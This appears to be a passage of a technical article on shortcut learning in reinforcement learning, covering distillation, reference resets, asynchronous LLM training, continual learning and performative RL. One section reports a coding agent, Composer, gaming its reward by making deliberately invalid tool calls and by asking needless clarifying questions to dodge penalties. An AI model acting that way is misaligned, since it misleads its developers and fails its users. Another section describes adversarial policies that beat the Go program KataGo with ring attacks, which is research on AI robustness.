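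The second test used Four Rooms, the grid world from the Explore-Go experiments, with a teacher trained by PPO and Explore-Go. Students did significantly better on unseen levels if their data included situations the teacher wouldn't normally reach. Averaging 10 students improved the results for every dataset. With the best data, the averaged policy clearly outperformed the teacher, and collecting those data added only about 12% to the teacher's 8 million training steps.

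The students benefited from the extra data when they learned the teacher's action probabilities in places that a separate exploring agent had visited. They did considerably worse when they copied the recorded actions from the same mixed dataset, because some of those actions came from the explorer, which was not pursuing the goal.

### Would the student copy the shortcut?

None of these experiments trained a teacher to use a known shortcut and then tested whether the student used it too, so the rest of the argument is an inference from how distillation works.

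Let *h* be the shortcut and *g* the intended rule, and suppose that they choose the same action in every training situation:

*h*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) for all *s* in *D*,

where *D* is the set of situations used for distillation. A student that copies the teacher perfectly on *D* could have learned either rule. In CoinRun, for example, the teacher's answers can't tell the student whether to head for the coin or for the end of the level.

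The student doesn't have to inherit the teacher's shortcut, but it has the same opportunity to learn it, and probably will if the cue is easy to extract. Small differences in the teacher's probabilities could make this more likely. For example, the teacher might assign a lower probability to its chosen action when the cue is partly hidden, and training the student to match those probabilities would further encourage it to use the cue.

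A network with new random weights might learn a different rule, since in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments the seed alone changed which colour the agents relied on. But which rule it learns is a matter of chance, and averaging over students doesn't change the odds. If seven students in ten would go left in a test and three would go right, their average policy goes left 70% of the time.

Igl and colleagues' method is more likely to help when a cue worked early in training and later stopped working. Suppose an agent first meets only rooms where the blue door is correct, and later meets many rooms where it isn't. The teacher may learn to choose correctly in all the training rooms while still relying on features it learned in the early ones. A fresh student sees the varied rooms from the beginning, so door color alone is never enough for it to choose correctly.

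The same method might do harm when there is policy confounding. Once an agent in the Frozen T-Maze has settled on its two routes, its location reveals the signal. A student trained only on those routes can ignore the signal from its first update onward, whereas the teacher also trained on some early wandering. Periodic resets with a large replay buffer should be safer, because the new network can learn from that wandering too if the buffer still contains it.

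Broader distillation data can also reinforce a shortcut. Suppose someone adds 1,000 rooms with swapped paint, and a teacher that relies on paint chooses the blue door, which is now wrong, in 950 of them. In the original rooms, the student could match the teacher by following either the paint or the bell. In the new rooms, following the paint matches the teacher far more often, so the student learns to make the same mistake. Extra data help if the teacher acts well in the new situations, as the Explore-Go teacher presumably did in most of Four Rooms. Otherwise, the student needs to learn from reward as well as from the teacher.

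The theorem about ensembles fits this pattern. Its guarantee could cover a change in background colour, because the best action stays the same. It doesn't apply when the coin is moved, because that changes the best action.

Researchers could test this directly with little compute. They could take CoinRun agents that run past the coin, distil each one into several students, then move the coin and compare how often the teachers and students collect it.

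### Resets in language-model training

Developers of language models also use the word "reset", but they usually mean something else. Reinforcement learning for these models often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective is

*J*(π) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where *J* is the average reward, KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from the reference's, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. A reference reset replaces π_ref with a copy of the latest model. The trained model keeps all its weights.

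*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a reset during long training runs. In one run, scores on programming problems suddenly fell, and in others progress stalled while the distance from the reference jumped. The developers then reset the reference and the optimiser states, which are running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its updates. Because they reset both at once, the account doesn't show which one mattered. Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser had almost no effect in their smaller agents.

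Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why reference resets could help, and name ProRL (2025), a method for prolonged training, and DeepSeek's models as examples of their use. Their theory concerns how often a model produces one of the best answers, which they measure by

*C*_π = E_*x* [1 / π(best answers | *x*)].

If a model gives a best answer to a question a quarter of the time, it needs four attempts on average to produce one. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average, yet ordinary training makes the best answer extremely rare even as the average reward rises. Learning then stalls because the model almost never produces the answer it should learn from. Penalizing the model for moving away from a fixed reference model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to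 be weak enough to let the model improve.

Regularly resetting the reference lets the model go far in small steps, even with a strong penalty. In a made-up example, a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and η is 1. With a fixed reference, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is to answer correctly 23% of the time. If the reference is reset each time the model reaches this balance, the figure rises to 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%.

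This procedure doesn't remove old features. Huang and colleagues' convergence guarantees even assume that the features stay fixed and only a simple layer on top of them learns. Reference resets therefore shouldn't have the effect that Igl and colleagues wanted from a fresh network.

Resetting the reference model could even make a shortcut harder to unlearn, although this too is an inference. Suppose a model originally searched the web on 1% of maths problems with an irrelevant tag, and reinforcement learning has raised this to 40%, even though the extra searches don't affect the reward. Counting only the decision to search, the KL distance from the original model is about 1.18, so the penalty pushes the model to stop searching needlessly. After a reset, the distance is 0, and going back to 1% would raise it to about 0.46, so the penalty now discourages the model from dropping the habit.

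## Does separating training updates from deployment help?

In the Pong training loop, each updated policy gathers the next batch of data, so a change in the agent's behaviour soon changes what it learns from. Engineers can weaken this feedback by having a fixed policy gather a large batch before the next update, by training the policy while an older copy generates the data, or by stopping all learning when they release the agent.

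The usual reasons for separating training updates from deployment are safety, cost and speed. The studies cited here measured reward, accuracy or the stability of training, and none tested whether an agent relied on a particular cue. Drawing conclusions about shortcuts therefore requires combining their results with those of experiments like the Frozen T-Maze.

Separating training updates from deployment probably can't do much about a cue that people built into the task. In CoinRun, the coin is at the end of the level no matter which policy gathers the data or how old that policy is. Separation matters more for cues that come from the agent's own behavior.

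### A few large batches

Putting a new policy to work can be costly or risky in areas such as health care, education and robotics, so someone should check each new policy first. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, therefore proposed a measure called deployment efficiency, which counts how many different policies gather data during training. If an algorithm makes *I* deployments and gathers *B* samples in each, its total is

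*I* × *B*.

Sample efficiency depends on this total, while deployment efficiency depends only on *I*. An algorithm that gathers a million samples in 5 deployments collects 200,000 each time, while one that changes its policy after every sample needs a million deployments. If every new policy has to pass a safety check, the second algorithm needs a million checks instead of 5. SAC, one of the algorithms in the relay experiments, normally works this way and makes between 100,000 and a million deployments on standard robot tasks.

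Matsushima and colleagues found that existing algorithms often made hardly any progress with so few deployments. Their own method, BREMEN, gets more out of each batch by learning a model of the environment:

1. The current policy gathers 100,000 or 200,000 steps of experience.
2. Several neural networks learn from all the batches so far to predict the next state from the current state and action.
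3. Another network learns to imitate the policy that gathered the latest batch. This copy becomes the starting point for the new policy.
4. The new policy practises in imagined runs, in which one of the prediction networks, chosen at random at each step, supplies the next state. Each update can change the policy only slightly.
5. The improved policy gathers the next batch.

The imitation step and the small updates are meant to keep the policy close to its predecessor. A policy that moves far away may reach states that the data don't cover, where the predictions are wrong, and then learn to exploit the errors.

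With BREMEN, four kinds of simulated robot learned to move successfully in 5 to 10 deployments. When Matsushima and colleagues ran SAC without the limit on deployments, it needed substantially fewer samples than BREMEN and sometimes reached a higher final reward.

### How few deployments can be enough?

Five deployments will not be enough for every task. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves lower bounds on the number of deployments needed in linear MDPs, a simplified class of tasks in which the reward and the chances of each next state are linear functions of *d* known features of each state and action. Each run lasts *H* steps. The agent may gather many runs per deployment, but their number, *N*, can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without that restriction, the agent could try an enormous collection of policies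 in one deployment and finish exploring.

If every deployed policy is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice in the same situation, the worst case requires on the order of *dH* deployments. Such a task has about *dH* independent directions to explore, and a deterministic policy covers only a few of them. If the agent can deploy any policy, including a random mixture of many, the worst case still requires on the order of

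*H* / ⌈log_*d*(*NH*)⌉

deployments, where the brackets mean rounding up. With *d* = 10, *H* = 100 and *N* = 1,000,000, this comes to 12.5, compared with 1,000 for deterministic policies. Cutting *N* to 10,000 raises it only to about 17. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the requirement grows, not the exact number.

The requirement depends on *H* because an agent can't plan how to explore a late stage before learning how to reach that stage. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment with several stages. If an early stage doesn't work, patients may drop out, leaving the doctors with too little data to improve the later stages. In Breakout, an agent can't see a nearly empty wall until it has learned to knock out most of the bricks.

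These bounds describe the hardest tasks in the class. Other tasks can need fewer deployments, for example if the agent can reach every state within a few steps. BREMEN's results are therefore consistent with the bounds, even though its robots could run for 1,000 steps.

Qiao and Wang (2022) showed in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that *H* deployments can be enough, which matches the lower bound for arbitrary policies up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm explores one step of the run at a time, each time using the earlier data to choose a mixture of policies that covers the possible features as well as it can. It ignores reward while exploring and can then compute a good policy for any reward function. The proof assumes that some policy can reach every direction in the feature space.

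The minimum also depends on how researchers set up the problem. In a related setting, where a learner queries the environment in batches, *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the number of batches must grow at least in proportion to log log *d*. This growth is extremely slow, but it means no fixed number of batches is enough for every problem.

All these results concern learning a good policy for the environment that supplies the data. They don't cover what happens when a cue later stops working.

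### Would large batches weaken a shortcut?

A fixed policy can't reinforce its own habits while it gathers a batch. If a T-Maze policy takes the route that matches the signal with probability 0.5, that probability stays the same for all 200,000 steps of the batch, so the agent's location doesn't help predict the signal.

Whether this helps depends on what the agent does with old batches. In a made-up example, five equally large batches come from policies that take the matching route with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 1 and 1. An agent that trains only on the last batch can forget the signal without losing any points. If it trains on all five, the average probability is 0.85, and forgetting the signal loses it an average of 0.3 points per run, again ignoring step penalties. The first batch is a fifth of the data, so retaining it keeps counterexamples in training, much like the large replay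 buffer that protected DQN.

BREMEN only partly benefits from this. Its prediction networks learn from every batch, but its new policy starts as a copy of the last one, so it could inherit a shortcut as a distilled student can. The imagined runs could make this worse. If BREMEN's prediction networks learned the same false rule for Pong as Dillies and colleagues' program, the opponent's paddle would follow the ball in every imagined game, and the policy would never train on a case where the cue fails.

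A few policies can gather varied data, so having few deployments does not necessarily produce the narrow data that create misleading cues. A single policy that chooses routes at random can take every route, while a million policies may all take the same one if each differs from the last by only one small update. An algorithm like Qiao and Wang's, which deliberately covers as many situations as possible, would probably try both routes after each signal, as long as its features record the signal. Large batches therefore seem most likely to help when the policies that gather them explore widely and the agent keeps the old data. BREMEN keeps each new policy close to the last one, which works against wide exploration.

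### When the learner runs ahead of its data

In language-model training, the main reason for separation is speed. Answers vary widely in length, so if training waits for the slowest answer in each batch, expensive hardware sits idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by letting one copy of the model generate answers while a second copy learns. The second copy then trains on answers from an older version of the model, and researchers call the number of updates between the two versions the lag or staleness.

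*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the copy of the model that generates answers received the learner's latest weights. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On a standard maths test, accuracy was 58.7% when the copy was updated after every training step, 58.9% when it was updated after every 100 steps, and 53.7% when it was never updated. Accuracy before training was 47.4%.

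The pattern was similar for everyday instructions, where another model judged the answers. The win rate was 83.1% with an update after every step, 81.6% with one after every 10 steps, and 53.2% with none. Some lag therefore did little harm, but the win rate was about 30 points lower when the data was never refreshed.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went much further with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Normally, they generated new answers after every 4 updates, or 1,024 times in a run of 4,096 updates. In the most extreme version, they generated answers only four times and used each collection for 1,024 updates. This is close to Matsushima and colleagues' setup, because generation and training alternated instead of running at the same time.

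The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in percent. The modified method is Tian and colleagues' own.

| Model | New answers every 4 updates | Every 1,024, standard GRPO | Every 1,024, modified | Training hours, first → last method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 → 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 → 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 → 12.4 |
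| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 → 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 → 51.3 |

Old answers made standard GRPO worse on every model, and the reason lies in how it limits change. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm computes

ρ = π(token) / β(token),

where π is the current model's probability for the token and β is the probability from the model that wrote the answer. If a token in a good answer has gone from 10% to 15%, ρ is 1.5. Standard GRPO stops making such a token more likely once ρ exceeds 1.2, and stops making tokens in bad answers less likely once ρ falls below 0.8. After hundreds of updates on the same answers, many tokens are outside these limits and no longer teach the model anything.

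Widening the limits to between 0 and 5 restored the early progress, but training later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to bad answers containing a token that the current model considers extremely unlikely. The model would almost never write the text after that token, yet training keeps updating the model on it. Ignoring the later text prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the unlikely token did not. Their modified method uses the wide limits and drops any bad answer that contains such a token.

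Fresh data still helped somewhat. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 48.0% with four rounds of generation, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. In a fully asynchronous test on the same model, the modified method reached 47.7% with a lag of up to 1,024 updates, compared with 47.9% for standard GRPO with a lag of up to 4. The share of time the learner spent waiting for answers fell from 24.2% to 0.6%.

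Asynchronous generation can also speed up distillation. In *Near-Policy*, Rang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small maths model about eight times faster than a strong rival method, with slightly higher accuracy.

### Accuracy is not stability

Tian and colleagues tested each model every 200 updates and reported the version with the best average benchmark score. This is a reasonable way to compare how good a model can get, but a run can score well on it and collapse afterwards.

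Other studies examined stability and found problems at much shorter lags. *GAC* (2026) compared lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32 updates and found that training reward and validation accuracy became less stable as the lag grew. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reported that allowing a larger lag slowed learning over the first 400 training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model.

These results are compatible with a run that tolerates a lag of 1,024 updates, because the number of updates is only a rough guide to how much the model has changed. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that the relevant measure is the difference between the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer and those of the model in training. Part of that difference doesn't come from lag, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from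 the same weights.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects how far the model moves. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied it together with the number of updates between refreshes, *S*, in two small Llama models. They found that the largest stable learning rate, η, was roughly proportional to 1/*S*, so the boundary between stable and unstable runs lay at a roughly constant value of

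*S* × η.

If the highest learning rate a model can tolerate is 0.000001 with a refresh every 8 updates, that limit would fall to about 0.00000025 with a refresh every 32.

A lower rate may also only postpone the collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly proportional to 1/η. If an unstable run collapses after 1,000 updates, halving its rate would therefore let it last about 2,000, unless the lower rate makes it stable. In a short experiment, such a run could easily look stable. The study used plain GRPO without correction for old data, so the exact boundary may not apply to methods like Tian and colleagues'.

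Neither accuracy nor stability shows whether a model has learned a shortcut, even though the maths benchmarks do test problems outside the training batches.

Ordinary lag is probably too short to affect shortcuts much. Suppose the probability of taking the matching route in the T-Maze rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over 1,000 updates. With a refresh every 16 updates, the data are on average 7.5 updates old. The older policy's probability is lower by about 0.004, so an agent that forgets the signal loses less than 0.01 extra points. If the original policy supplied the data for all 1,000 updates, forgetting the signal would lose the agent a full point throughout. Only a very long lag would preserve much of the early variety, and long lags need special methods to keep training stable.

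Using data from an older copy of the model wouldn't solve the problem Yang and colleagues found with web searches either. If the web index tag appears only on factual questions, it will appear only on those questions in the older copy's data too.

IMPALA's advantage on altered Atari games is the closest thing to evidence for asynchronous training, but it may have other causes. A useful experiment would train several agents that differ only in lag, then change a known cue.

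### Freezing the agent at release

Most agents stop learning when their developers release them. The main argument for this is safety. Testers can examine a fixed policy at length and record how it fails, and the policy they approve is the one people will use.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue instead that a deployed agent should keep learning wherever it still receives a trustworthy reward. They point out that the world changes after release, partly because of the agent's own actions. People's goals also change, and situations arise that training didn't cover. A frozen policy then gets worse until someone intervenes, and both the decline and the intervention carry risks. They accept that some agents don't need to keep learning, such as a checkers program that already plays perfectly.

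A simulated pendulum that the agent has to swing upright illustrates the argument. In one version, the joint gradually rusts, so lifting it takes more and more force. One agent learned continually for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. With the ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. With the rusting one, the copies got worse while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

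This experiment is a fair demonstration that a frozen agent can't adapt to a changing task, but the task was small and designed to change. Rust changes which action is right, so the agent's failure isn't due to shortcut learning. In Pong with a hidden opponent, by contrast, the right action stays the same and only the cue disappears.

Behdin and colleagues also describe a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021, which matches drivers with riders and keeps learning from the results. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. These results are encouraging, but they don't come from a comparison with a frozen copy of the same system, so continual learning may not explain the whole gain. Another of their examples is Cursor, a code editor whose suggestion model learns from users in cycles of a few hours.

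Continual learning could remove a shortcut if the agent meets counterexamples after release and receives the right reward for them. Suppose an agent has learned to walk to the blue door, and after release the bell hangs above the grey door in 2% of rooms. A frozen agent will keep failing in those rooms, while an agent that keeps learning loses reward there, which can push it to look for the bell. A similar share of counterexamples made a large difference in CoinRun.

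If the cue keeps working after release, continual learning won't train the agent to stop using it, and could even create a new shortcut, as longer training did for the PPO agents in the T-Maze. The decisions Lyft's system makes also affect the data it learns from, since each match moves a driver and changes which matches are possible next. An agent like this could come to rely on patterns that exist only because of its own behavior.

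*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a compromise in which language-model agents keep their weights frozen but receive feedback from their earlier work. This feedback could show an agent that a cue is misleading. It could also record a false rule that happened to work, and the agent would then rely on a shortcut stored in the feedback instead of in its weights.

If an agent keeps learning after release, a test before release covers only the version tested. Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring the agent's performance, changes in its data and its safety limits, and keeping a fallback policy ready. Those checks would not reveal a new shortcut while the cue it relies on still accompanied success. Testers would have to repeat one-factor tests as the policy changes to find it.

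## Does retraining a deployed agent more often remove its shortcuts?

Developers can retrain a deployed agent at intervals instead of letting it learn continually. They collect data from the version in use, train a new version on that data and release it. As with continual learning, the new version will drop a shortcut only if the shortcut fails somewhere in the new data and the failure lowers the agent's reward. The update must also change the agent's general rule, so that the agent acts correctly in similar cases missing from the data.

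Suppose the door agent works in 10,000 rooms a day and fails in the 2% that have a bell above the grey door. Daily retraining provides 200 failures per round, and retraining every six hours provides 50. The daily total is the same, but with the shorter interval the agent makes fewer mistakes before the first correction. If a faulty sensor rewards the agent for leaving through either door, the agent learns nothing from the 200 failures. If all 200 rooms happen to have a carpet, the agent may learn to use the grey door only in carpeted rooms.

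### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Composer is a language-model agent that writes and edits code inside Cursor's editor. In March 2026, the company described how it retrains Composer on people's responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give the steps:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of use.
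2. Cursor's software turns these responses into rewards.
3. A training algorithm adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

Composer's earlier training uses simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce the computer quite well, but not the person giving the instructions. Real use can therefore expose failures that never occur in the simulation, which is a good reason to retrain on data from real use.

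Their reason for the short cycle is that nearly all the data then come from the same version of the model that is being trained. The rewards are noisy, so training needs large batches to make progress. Older data would make training harder, and would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. (The experiments on data lag suggest that long delays can work with special methods, but those used maths problems with clear right answers.)

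Cursor ran A/B tests of the approach on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not compare the five-hour cycle with a daily or weekly one, so the results don't show whether retraining more often caused the gains. The figures are also Cursor's own and come without sample sizes or margins of error. Composer 1.5 is no longer the newest model, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes its successors, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5.

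### Two ways to avoid a penalty

While training on real use, Composer learned two behaviours that protected it from bad rewards without helping anyone.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which the agent reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no negative reward.

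A made-up example shows why broken calls could raise the agent's average reward. Suppose a good result gets a reward of 1, a bad one gets −1, and a broken call counts as 0 because the example is discarded. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, trying gets −0.4 on average, so a broken call is better. If a broken call also gets −1, trying is better whenever there is any chance of success. Cursor made essentially this change by including broken calls as negative examples.

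Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

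Both behaviours are reward hacking by the definitions used here. Cursor's software removed the broken calls from the training data, even though they happened in real use. The reward didn't penalise the needless questions, which stayed in the data. Cursor corrected both behaviours by changing how it computed reward, much as Yang and colleagues did with their penalty for needless searches. If Cursor had retrained Composer every hour under the old reward, Composer would probably have learned the same behaviours sooner.

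A short retraining cycle lets developers release a correction quickly. Jackson and colleagues also argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to get work done will object, which makes each attempt a bug report. This is plausible for failures that people notice immediately. But Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security flaw in accepted code could easily take months to surface. Until then, the edit would count as a success in every retraining round.

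The company expects agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback from users less often. It also expects the feedback to be clearer, because people will be judging a complete result. If feedback takes a day to arrive, retraining the agent every five hours would help little.

### Go programs that misjudge rings of stones

Go has a simpler reward, since the program either wins or loses. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

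Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This version won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. After the researchers added a rule against such early passes, it lost all 1,000 test games.

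A new opponent trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

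The opponent plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo seems to judge whether a group is safe with a shortcut, a rule that works in ordinary games but fails on rings. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The signals differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. This ties the failure to the ring but doesn't reveal what rule the network uses.

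In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from positions where this attack was under way. These made up 0.08% of its games against itself. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

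### More rounds, and still a new weakness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new opponents against each. The table shows how often these opponents won by attacking rings. The last column compares the computing power used to train the opponent with that used to train the defender.

| Defence | Opponent's wins, by defender's visits per move | Opponent's computing power, share of defender's |
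|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Different network architecture | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

KataGo's developers continued its defence by adding new hand-built positions, until a few tenths of a percent of its games started from such positions. The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Another opponent got it to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

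For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to beat that opponent more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The researchers then trained the opponent again, and it usually found another version of the attack.

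The ninth version of KataGo could beat all the earlier opponents but not the newest one. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo. A separate opponent that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. But that opponent won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence offered some protection.

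For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the older design might learn a local rule that fails on large groups. The new program had the same weakness. At 512 visits, it even lost 2.5% of games to the original opponent, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play training a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely see the positions that would correct the weakness.

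In the nine-round experiment, the training data included the failures and the reward penalised them, but KataGo still lacked a general rule. A person can answer all these ring attacks the same way, by capturing the small enemy group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo seems to have learned defences against particular versions of the attack.

This is the best evidence here that repeated retraining can leave a shortcut in place, but it doesn't show that retraining can never work. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, which limited how many the program could learn from. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be sufficient, and they suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computing power. They also mention ResTNet (2024), which combines the two network designs. It handled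 a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

Another of their suggestions is to keep updating the program while an opponent is learning to attack it. Neither Go study tested this. Suppose an opponent needs 20 days to find a new attack after each fix, and the developers need 5 days to fix the program again. The opponent can then exploit the program for 5 days out of every 25, or 20% of the time. If a fix takes one day, this falls to about 5%. Faster retraining reduces the damage but leaves the underlying weakness, which the next attack can use.

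### When a policy changes its own environment

The Go researchers changed the opponent on purpose, but an agent's environment can also change because people react to the agent. For example, users of a recommender system change their habits, and pedestrians behave differently around self-driving cars. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study what happens when developers keep retraining an agent in such a setting.

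Let *M*(π) be the environment that results from deploying policy π, and let *J*(π; *M*) be the average reward of π in environment *M*. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would do better in the environment it has produced:

*J*(π; *M*(π)) ≥ *J*(π′; *M*(π)) for every π′.

Retraining on perfect data from *M*(π) then gives no reason to change the policy. A policy is performatively optimal if it does at least as well as any other policy would after the environment had reacted to that policy instead:

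*J*(π; *M*(π)) ≥ *J*(π′; *M*(π′)) for every π′.

Retraining can settle on a stable policy that earns less than the one it replaced. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, *a* and *b*, where the deployed policy chooses *a* with probability θ. Action *a* earns 1/2 − εθ and action *b* earns 1/2 + εθ, with ε between 0 and 1/4. If ε is 0.2, a policy that chooses *a* a quarter of the time averages 0.525. In that environment *b* earns 0.55 and *a* only 0.45, so retraining produces a policy that always chooses *b*. Both actions then earn 0.5, so further retraining finds no gain in switching back.

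*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proposes a method that aims for the optimal policy instead. The method estimates how deploying slightly different policies would change the reward, including through the environment's reaction. Chen and Huang prove that it gets close to the optimum in reasonable time, provided that the environment reacts smoothly and a term that keeps the policy varied is strong enough to outweigh the reaction.

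### When retraining settles and when it cycles

Retraining may also never settle on one policy. Suppose a navigation app sends a share θ of drivers along route A and the rest along route B. Congestion makes A worth 1 − θ and B worth θ. If everyone takes A, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so the retrained app sends everyone to B. The next version sends them all back to A. Retraining twice as often would only make the traffic switch routes twice as often.

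Smaller changes can stop the cycle. Suppose the app also pays a penalty for uneven traffic, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared shares. As long as the result lies between 0 and 1, the next share θ′ satisfies

θ′ − 1/2 = −(θ − 1/2) / λ.

With λ = 2, the share on route A goes from 100% to 25%, then 62.5%, then 43.75%, and approaches an even split. With λ = 1, it keeps switching between 100% and 0%.

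Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. Repeated retraining approaches a stable policy if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment, and if a penalty like the one above is strong enough. With *S* states, the required strength is

λ > 12*S*^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5*S*ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly rewards and transitions react to the policy, and γ sets how much future reward counts. The guarantee is very cautious. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, it requires λ to be about 76,000.

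Much weaker penalties worked in the experiments, where one agent steered a figure through a grid and other agents could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when the other agents reacted very sharply to changes in the first agent's policy. When they reacted more smoothly, retraining settled once the penalty was strong enough.

### What waiting longer does

In the traffic example, congestion reacts immediately, so waiting longer between updates would change nothing. Waiting is more useful when the environment reacts slowly, because data collected just after a release partly reflect the previous policy. If people complete half of their remaining adjustment each week, about 3% of the total adjustment is left after 5 weeks. If they complete a tenth each week, 59% is left after 5 weeks, and reaching 3% takes 33 weeks.

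Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, compare three schedules for this case. One retrains after every round of data collection. Another keeps the same policy for several rounds, then retrains on data from the last round only. The third, their own method, also keeps the policy for several rounds but retrains on data from all the rounds since the last update, with more from the recent ones.

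According to the proofs, waiting between retrainings reduces the number of retrainings needed to approach a stable policy, though it may increase the total number of rounds. A grid-world experiment compared retraining every round with the two methods that waited three rounds. The method that mixed data from all three rounds approached its final behaviour fastest, probably in part because it used more data for each update.

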